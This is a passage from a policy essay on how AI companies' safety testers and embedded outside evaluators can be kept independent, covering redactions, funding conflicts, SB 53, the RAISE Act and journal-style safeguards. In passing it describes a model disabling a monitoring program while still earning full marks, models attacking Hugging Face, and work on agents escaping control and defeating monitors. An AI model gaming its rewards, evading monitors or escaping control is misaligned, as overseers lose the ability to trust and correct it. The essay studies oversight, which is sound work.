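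The edit was small, and it is normal to keep drafts confidential. But the deleted passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. It could have shown readers how OpenAI's account of its criteria changed between the draft and the published paper.

Under the 2026 arrangements, the companies no longer approve the whole report, but they can have parts of it redacted. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

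Transluce also has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has agreed to show Transluce at least one such model, and if that model turned out to be unusually deceptive, Transluce would have to leave that finding out of the public report.

The full version would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. OpenAI's executives could therefore redact a worrying result from the public version, but they couldn't keep it from the committee that way. This would give evaluators a more reliable way to reach the committee than OpenAI's own testers appear to have.

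### When a finding depends on an employee's word

The rules are stricter for anything an evaluator learns in conversation. Under the rules Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

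Suppose Apollo reads 1,000 transcripts from a training run and finds 40 in which the model switched off a monitoring program and still got full marks. An OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that the team noticed this in the spring and left the grading alone because a fix would have delayed the run. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the researcher's statement, and OpenAI declines.

Apollo can still report its conclusion from the transcripts that training sometimes rewarded the model for disabling a monitor, which contradicts the first of the four claims. OpenAI might have the transcripts and the details of the grading system redacted. Apollo could then tell readers that it had seen evidence withheld from them.

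Apollo can't report that the team knew unless it finds another source. A dated entry in the training records would probably be enough. A discussion on Slack, the messaging app OpenAI's staff use, might be too, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators has access to it. Without a second source, the report could say only that Apollo couldn't establish whether staff had known about the problem, and that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation. It's unclear how precisely Apollo could describe the missing statement, because a precise description would reveal what the researcher had said.

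Readers would learn less from the refusal than they might think. Say they would have considered such a statement 70% likely to be true. If OpenAI refuses to attest to every false statement and to half of the true but embarrassing ones, the refusal should lower their estimate to about 54%:

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.54

If OpenAI refused every embarrassing statement, true or false, the estimate would stay at 70%. The refusal would make the statement more credible only if OpenAI refused true statements more often than false ones. The company has a fair reason for the rule, since employees do get things wrong and a rumour in an official-looking report could do damage. But a reader can't tell whether the company is correcting a rumour or hiding a fact.

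The request for an attestation could also expose the researcher. If only three people worked on the grading and Apollo had spoken to one of them, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. Korbak says that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, so a cautious employee might decide to tell Apollo nothing useful. Apollo would then have nothing to ask OpenAI to attest to, and no refusal to report.

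### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the most detailed result so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so its terms may not match those of the permanent arrangement. METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

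Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, but said this was very uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk and printed a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

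METR's analysis of benchmark scores put the speed-up at 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any speed-up, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic was fitting almost three years of earlier progress into one. METR could narrow this range using evidence that readers will never see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

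Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it has discovered how to make research faster, publishing the method would help competitors speed up, which Amodei wanted to avoid. Anthropic would also lose its lead, so it has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason for the same redactions. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish is also one of the two people who decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate.

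Even so, the public learned how close Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI was to a factor of two. Anthropic had left this out of the public version of its August risk report, which made the defensible statement that the speed-up was less than two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

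METR published a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two disagreed about interpretation, which is where an internal team is most exposed to pressure, and METR could publish its view.

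But METR had published criticism without being embedded. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic then gave METR more access, which is some evidence that the company doesn't punish criticism.

Deeper access may bring more redactions. Earlier in 2026, METR had examined how AI agents might escape control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That report covered a different subject, and the speed of a company's research is probably a more valuable secret than the weaknesses of its monitoring. But an evaluator that learns more secrets will have more that it can't print. Deeper access is worth the redactions if people trust METR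 to describe fairly what it saw, but those who don't might prefer a less informed report that they could check.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and desks.

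Accenture's position is different because Anthropic is funding its work directly. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither option existed yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

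OpenAI said in 2025 that it never made payment depend on an evaluator's results. That rules out the crudest kind of influence, but an evaluator may still be thinking about the next contract. If several AI companies paid into one fund and someone else chose the evaluators, a company could not stop paying an evaluator that had annoyed it.

A pooled fund wouldn't remove Accenture's larger conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a business partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies also sell services together. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious flaw in Claude, they could damage a product that their colleagues were recommending to clients, so they might feel pressure to hold back even if Anthropic never threatened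 them.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard, published in its October update, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could reply that it is far too large to depend on one client and knows how businesses use these models in practice. Both points have some merit, but Accenture's evaluators would be more convincing if they published something that hurt Claude's sales.

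An evaluator that AI companies don't pay can also depend on them. METR needs access to the leading models to do the work its funders support, and the companies decide whether it gets that access. An evaluator with a guaranteed five-year contract might even feel freer than an unpaid one that must ask for access every few months.

### Disputes, conflicts and endings

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to the executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or take a concern directly to the committee if that process isn't enough. Because the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, OpenAI still makes the final decision. *CMAJ*'s editor has a similar right of appeal to the association's board.

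OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period normally stops an evaluator's staff from going straight to work for a company they have just evaluated, since the prospect of a well-paid job there could make them lenient.

Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI shows a conflict on a larger scale. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal shows that Goodfire wants to stay separate. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much of a check on the company.

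The agreements also differ in how they can end. Amodei promised permanent access, but Anthropic controls the offices and the accounts, so it could probably shut METR out within a day, though doing so after a public promise would be embarrassing. OpenAI wouldn't have to revoke access, because Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access but haven't settled the details. If OpenAI disliked the first report, it could let the plan lapse, much as Elsevier let Moulin's contract run out.

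### Does OpenAI's pilot keep Altman's promise?

Critics think the arrangement plainly doesn't supply the missing independence, and the documents support them on access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Von Arx, who said that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

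Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had dismissed Korbak six weeks earlier, but he knows from the Hugging Face investigation what outside evaluators need. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a later and weaker set of promises, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

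OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The pilot still has value as a first step. Mowshowitz thinks it breaks the promise, but he also welcomed it because OpenAI chose credible partners for useful investigations without being forced to. Limited access can also produce results. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents after attacking it for three weeks, work that didn't require reading everyone's messages.

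A narrow assignment suits a question like "Can a model get past this monitor?" but suits questions about the company much less well. An outsider would most likely learn whether managers ignored a warning, or whether a team softened its report before a launch, from an unplanned conversation or an old message thread, and OpenAI has restricted both. The evaluators in the pilot will therefore probably learn more about OpenAI's models than about how OpenAI treats the people who test them.

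### What the company can still control

An embedded evaluator has much less to lose than an employee. In the earlier example, a tester who valued publishing at 1 and the job at 20 kept quiet whenever the chance of dismissal was above 5%. If OpenAI barred an Apollo researcher from its offices, the researcher would still work for Apollo. The loss might be only 3, in which case the researcher would speak up whenever the chance of being barred was below about 33%.

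Apollo's managers might be more cautious, because the whole organisation could lose access. An AI company can't promote or demote individual evaluators, but it can reward their employer with another assignment. Having several evaluators at the same company would help, because one might report a finding that another played down. At OpenAI, though, each evaluator covers a different subject, so they will seldom be able to check one another's conclusions.

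The company also still influences how much time evaluators get and what they can access. In six weeks, evaluators may be able to judge a set of tests but not discover which tests are missing. The company can also publish a finding's main conclusion while removing the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

None of these agreements appears to let an evaluator stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI could accept all of Apollo's findings and still launch the model the next day. Publishing the report in time would at least make that decision visible.

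The arrangements do the least for the internal safety team. Suppose an OpenAI tester believes that a manager has buried an alarming result. Apollo would be an obvious place to report it, but if the tester isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can discuss the matter properly with the tester. Anthropic's September announcement is more promising because it describes evaluators who speak directly to employees, but those employees still depend on Anthropic for their jobs.

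## Which journal safeguards would protect an AI company's safety team?

Embedded evaluators do little to protect a company's own testers, so the testers' position inside the company still matters. Journals have tried six safeguards that might strengthen that position: dismissal only for stated reasons after an independent review, a written mandate, direct access to the board, the final say over publication, an oversight committee, and a right to make interference public.

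An AI company could adopt any of these next week and drop it the week after, unless a law or a contract prevented that.

### What is law and what is only promised

California's SB 53 gives safety staff the most direct protection. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the American law firm DWT (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

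These companies must not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so most of a safety team probably qualifies. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

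But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that apparently neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a human-directed cyberattack of any size would qualify. The law also doesn't protect contractors, although companies often hire them as red teamers. Early drafts included them, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

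The protection is broader for reports that a company has violated SB 53 itself. California law protects any employee who reports such a violation to the government, and a large developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI's models might therefore have attacked Hugging Face without triggering a report in either state, unless they had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

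The RAISE Act seems to have lost its employee protections. The bill contained them in May 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). None of the ten sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is about employees, and DWT's summary of the final version mentions no such protection. Testers in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, whose stronger version took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. That law also covers independent contractors, according to a statement reproduced by Vote Smart. A contractor on a red team may therefore be safer in New York than in California.

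Both state laws could be weakened. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks these two could be prime targets.

In Europe, the AI Act has imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a company assigns responsibility for managing serious risks, gives the people responsible enough resources, and promotes a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of such a culture include not retaliating against people who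 give the authorities information about these risks. This is weaker than a ban on retaliation, but it mentions negative evaluations and hostile workplaces as well as dismissal.

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised four layers of protection: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports.

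The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on dates with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the four layers limits a company's power to dismiss the people who do the work.

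### Dismissal only after an independent review

A review before dismissal limits the threat that employees fear most. In the earlier example, a panel that stopped one in three unjustified dismissals would cut the tester's risk of being fired from 6% to 4%, which is low enough for the tester to speak up. The panel would do little to protect the tester from dull assignments or a missed promotion.

No leading AI company appears to have promised such a review. SB 53 helps employees only after the company has retaliated, but it then makes the company's defence difficult. The employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons.

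Say a court thinks it 60% likely that the company would have done so. That would be enough to win most civil cases. The "clear and convincing" standard has no official number, but lawyers often put it at around 75%, so this company would lose.

The penalties are less impressive. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, and a judge can temporarily block a dismissal after considering its chilling effect on other covered employees. Commentators disagree about whether an employee who wins would receive damages. The Institute expects so, but Tech Policy Press criticised the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and predicted expensive litigation over the remedies.

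An AI company would need to limit who the journal rule covers. A journal has one editor-in-chief, but a large AI company may have hundreds of people doing safety work, and it can't assemble a panel of experts whenever one of them performs badly. It could guarantee a panel review to the head of safety and the people who sign risk assessments, and to other employees if the case against them involved a safety finding or their contact with an outside evaluator.

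The AI company should also leave out the exception for disagreement over long-term editorial direction. Its equivalent would be disagreement over the company's direction, which could cover almost anyone who repeatedly argued for slower releases.

### Employees whom the law already protects

European law already limits companies' power to dismiss some employees whose job requires them to judge their employer.

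A data protection officer checks whether an organisation handles personal information lawfully. Under Article 38 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, an employer may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the employer must provide the necessary resources.

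An employer can still dismiss the officer for another reason, so the protection depends on how easily the employer can find one. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the work. German law is stricter than the GDPR and allows such a dismissal only for a cause serious enough to justify firing someone without notice. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 that countries may keep stricter rules like this, as long as the rules don't protect officers who can't or won't do the job properly. Under the GDPR alone, the officer would have had to show that the reorganisation was really a response to the data protection work. This matters for AI companies because OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times without any sign that it wanted to punish anyone.

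Banks have a different rule. Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which member states have had to apply since the start of 2014, requires a bank's head of risk management to be independent of the departments that lend and trade. The head of risk can go directly to the board when necessary, and the bank can't remove them without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. A chief executive who wants to remove the head of risk therefore needs that approval whatever reason they give, which avoids the argument about motives in the Leistritz case.

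In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, coordinated an investigation of data protection officers that received more than 17,000 responses. Most officers said that they had the skills they needed and did not receive instructions about their work. But some lacked resources or had other duties that conflicted with the job, and not all officers reported to top management. This survey, too, missed people who had already lost the job. Regulators do punish some violations. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer also managed two companies whose data processing the officer was supposed to check.

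The research on banks measures results rather than opinions. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

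Banks that were already cautious may have been more likely to hire strong risk officers, so the officers may not have caused the caution. The banks were also American, so the European rule on dismissals did not cover them. The studies support giving risk officers status and access to the board, but they don't test whether protecting them from dismissal works.

The British bank HBOS shows why it matters who conducts a review. It dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, several years before the financial crisis. Moore later told Parliament he had warned the bank it was growing too fast. HBOS said he had lost his job in a reorganisation, and the accounting firm KPMG investigated and found against him. But HBOS had chosen and paid KPMG, which was also its auditor. Few people found KPMG's report convincing after the bank had to be rescued in 2008.

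### The October dismissals under the journal rule

OpenAI said it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for a breach of trust. ICMJE accepts that kind of reason for dismissing an editor, so its rule would not have stopped OpenAI from opening a case, but the independent review would have changed more.

A suitable panel might have had an employment lawyer, a security specialist and a safety researcher, none of them working for OpenAI or a competitor. METR and Redwood Research could not have supplied members, because the researchers' contact with those organisations was part of the dispute. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have appointed the panel from a list drawn up before anyone was under suspicion. OpenAI's executives would have been a poor choice to appoint it, since Wang had opened one executive's email.

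Even when a suspected leak is urgent, the company doesn't have to dismiss anyone immediately. OpenAI could have cut off the three researchers' access within minutes and kept paying them while the panel worked, much as *JAMA* put its editor on leave.

The panel would have needed OpenAI's policy on sensitive information as it stood on each relevant date, because Korbak and colleagues say the rules were still developing at the time. It would also have looked at Korbak's instructions for dealing with METR and at how OpenAI had treated other people who broke the same rules. Wang's case would have been simpler to check. IT records should show whether she had asked the department to remove her access, and the executive could have confirmed how soon she reported opening the message.

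Each researcher should have received written allegations detailed enough to answer, which Korbak says he never got. The board committee would have received the full report. The public would have needed only two or three sentences on which rule each person broke, whether the panel agreed with the dismissal, and whether contact with outside evaluators was part of the case. None of that would have revealed how Astra works. ICMJE doesn't require owners to publish such a statement, so an AI company would have to add this to the rule.

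If the panel had found that one of the three sent an outsider a document that the policy clearly prohibited sharing, the journal rule would not have protected that person's job, nor is it meant to. The panel might have recommended a warning if OpenAI had treated similar breaches leniently, but it could also have agreed that dismissal was right.

The review would still have helped the people who stayed. They would have known that the offence was sending that document, and that they could go on talking to METR. Chan reported that OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". An independent finding would also have given the remaining staff a better reason to trust OpenAI.

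SB 53 would probably have been less useful to the three than a panel. The law doesn't cover disclosures to METR, so it wouldn't protect an employee for warning METR about a catastrophic danger. The researchers would have had to show that a report to a manager, an authorised colleague or the government contributed to their dismissal, and their letter doesn't describe a particular report of that kind.

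### A written mandate

An editor's contract can set out what the editor controls. A similar document for a safety team could guarantee access to the helpful-only version of a model, a share of computing power and a minimum period for testing. This would make it harder for the company to influence the team by limiting its access, computing power or time, which a rule on dismissal mostly doesn't prevent.

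AI companies already have part of this in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangers the companies test for but give less detail about what the testers can demand. A framework might commit the company to testing for biological risks without specifying that the team gets the model three weeks before launch.

This safeguard could work better at an AI company than at a journal. Nobody could fine the Canadian Medical Association when it ignored the rule about consulting its journal's committee, but SB 53 gives a large developer's framework legal force. If the company promised three weeks in its published framework and then allowed four days, it would have violated the framework. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the law would protect an employee who reported the breach to the government.

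The company could still change the framework, but SB 53 and, from January, the RAISE Act require it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. If it cut the time its testers get, it would at least have to explain why in public.

Penalties for breaking specific promises give companies a reason to make vague ones. Google DeepMind's reference to "the appropriate governance function", for example, would be very hard to violate. Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring frameworks to state minimum testing times and access rights, which SB 53 doesn't do.

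### Direct access to the board

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to promise its testers a direct route to the board. SB 53 provides an indirect one by requiring large developers to have an anonymous channel through which covered employees can report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report or its response with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

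Three months is a long time in AI development. If a company passed reports to its directors only once a quarter, the average report would wait about six weeks. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be "Critical", so many reports made during that period would have reached the directors after the launch.

The channel also has a legal gap that the Institute for Law & AI noticed. Employees may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. A tester with an honest but poorly supported worry can therefore use the channel but has no protection under that ban if the company identifies them.

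Boards could adopt the bank rule for the head of safety almost unchanged. They could meet this person regularly without other executives present, and add an urgent route for concerns about a model close to release. The Accord's board committee could hold these meetings from January 2027. But access to the board would help less where directors depend on the chief executive. At Meta, a tester who went over Mark Zuckerberg's head would be appealing to a board chaired by Zuckerberg, who also controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

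### The final say over publication

Of the journal safeguards, this one suits an AI company's safety team least. It would stop an owner from suppressing, delaying or burying a finding, but publishing some findings would help an attacker, and publishing others would let a competitor copy the model.

The law limits how a company can describe its risks to the public, but it doesn't give the testers control over that description. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the RAISE Act has a similar ban. A company may redact trade secrets or dangerous details from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the complete version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company could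 probably call an alarming result "inconclusive" without breaking the law if it had some argument for doing so.

Testers could instead have the right to approve the description of their own results. METR has this right over its summaries in Anthropic's system cards. If the company and its testers couldn't agree on the wording, the card could include a short dissent from the testers, with any dangerous details removed. The company would still choose the release date and decide what else to publish, but it would have to publish the dissent by that date.

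### An oversight committee

OpenAI and Anthropic each have an oversight body, but neither does the work of a journal's oversight committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. Neither seems to have a published duty to hear a tester who says that a manager changed a rating or cut the testing time after a bad result.

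Adding that duty would be fairly easy, but making the committee permanent is harder, as *CMAJ*'s history showed. OpenAI's committee has some outside support. Delaware's attorney general, who supervises the non-profit behind the company, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 on the condition that it keep the committee, so abolishing it would risk a dispute with a state official.

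The committees that the Accord requires have no comparable support. The Accord calls for an "independent" committee of the board, but every member would be a company director. *JAMA*'s committee included representatives of scientists and editors. An AI company could similarly add one member elected by its safety staff and one chosen by an outside scientific body. The company would want to screen outside members because they would need access to secrets, but it should not be able to reject people just because they had criticised it.

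### A right to make interference public

AI testers have no journal of their own where they can report interference, and SB 53 doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist. The law exempts employees' reports to the attorney general from public records requests. Starting on 1 January 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary that combines these reports and removes the names. Readers might learn that safety staff made 12 reports, but not which company the reports were about.

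European law goes further. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It sometimes protects people who go public, for example if they have already told the authorities and nobody acted, or if the public is in imminent danger.

Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. But an employee who revealed a test result could still be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

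The right would be much safer if it covered only interference with testers' work, and not what they found. A tester could then say that an executive had refused access to a version of the model, but not what that version can do. An internal team could publish a record of refused requests every few months, much as Transluce plans to do for its pilot at OpenAI.

Some accusations would be unfair, because people who lose an argument may sincerely believe somebody interfered. A company could reduce this problem by defining interference in advance. Shortening the tests after an unfavourable result would count, but disagreeing with the testers and recording the reasons would not. An oversight committee could give the company two weeks to reply and then publish both accounts.

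### The six safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Influence it blocks | What AI companies have now | Legal support | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for stated reasons after independent review | Firing people, and the fear of it | No published promise of a review | SB 53 bans some retaliation; the GDPR and EU bank law protect comparable jobs | In altered form, for senior staff and safety-related cases |
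| Written mandate | Too little time, money or access | Frameworks that describe tests more than testers' rights | SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind large developers to their own frameworks | Whole |
| Direct access to the board | Managers who hold back bad news | Indirect or late access | SB 53's anonymous channel and quarterly reports; the Accord's committee is voluntary | Whole, for the head of safety |
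| Final say over publication | Suppression, delay and misleading presentation | The company decides | Bans on misleading statements; rules on redactions | Not at all; testers could approve the account of their own results |
| Oversight committee | Executives judging their own disputes | Bodies that oversee models or choose directors | Mostly voluntary; Delaware's conditions support OpenAI's committee | In altered form, with outside members |
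| Right to make interference public | Hidden pressure | Limited promises about non-disparagement | EU law protects some public disclosures; SB 53 protects reports to officials | In altered form, without the dangerous details |

### Should AI companies have internal auditors?

Somebody would have to check whether a company followed these rules. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving this job to an internal audit team, which banks and many other large companies already have.

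Schuett used a standard model with three lines of defence. At an AI company, the people who build and release models would be the first line, because they manage the risks in their own work. Risk and safety specialists would be the second line, advising and challenging the first. The third would be internal auditors, who would work for the company but report to the board on whether the other two lines were doing their jobs.

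The auditors could review the safety team's work without repeating its tests. They might pick 20 evaluations from the past year and check when the testers received each model, whether they got the computing power they had asked for, and how the conclusions changed between the first draft and the system card. If the conclusions of 14 evaluations had become milder after executives read the drafts, the board would want to know why. Each change might look reasonable on its own, so people would notice the pattern only by comparing the evaluations. Schuett also suggested that whistleblowers could take their concerns to the auditors.

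Auditing causes delay, the objection executives are most likely to raise. Researchers would have to take time from their work to keep records and answer questions, and a company in a close race might lose a few days on each release. Schuett accepted that the auditors would add friction. But a company could avoid much of the delay by auditing completed evaluations instead of making each launch wait for approval.

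Schuett also acknowledged that senior managers could capture the auditors, who are still employees. The auditors may hope for promotion or come to share the executives' view of what matters. Reporting to the board helps only if the board also chooses the team's leader and sets that person's pay.

The auditors may also know too little to judge the safety tests. An accountant can confirm that a test took place on the right date, but may not know whether it was too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Most people who could tell are safety researchers, and an AI company would probably rather have them testing models. A team with both could check more, although it might still miss a danger that nobody in the field understands yet. Most evidence about internal audit also comes from other industries, where the risks are better known.

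In the Accord, the six companies have promised something close to Schuett's proposal. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the promise to "empower an internal team" to make sure that controls and monitoring work as intended. The team will report to the board committee, but the Accord's description of it doesn't specify who appoints its leader or who can dismiss them. A company could meet the deadline by designating its existing safety team as the internal team, which would then be checking its own work.

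The outside auditor could catch this if it is independent enough of the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but HBOS's use of its own auditor to investigate Moore's dismissal suggests the worry is reasonable.

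Under EU law, a bank needs its board's approval to remove its head of risk. Since January 2026, member states have had to extend this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. An AI company that forms its new internal safety team by 31 December could put the same condition in the team leader's contract.
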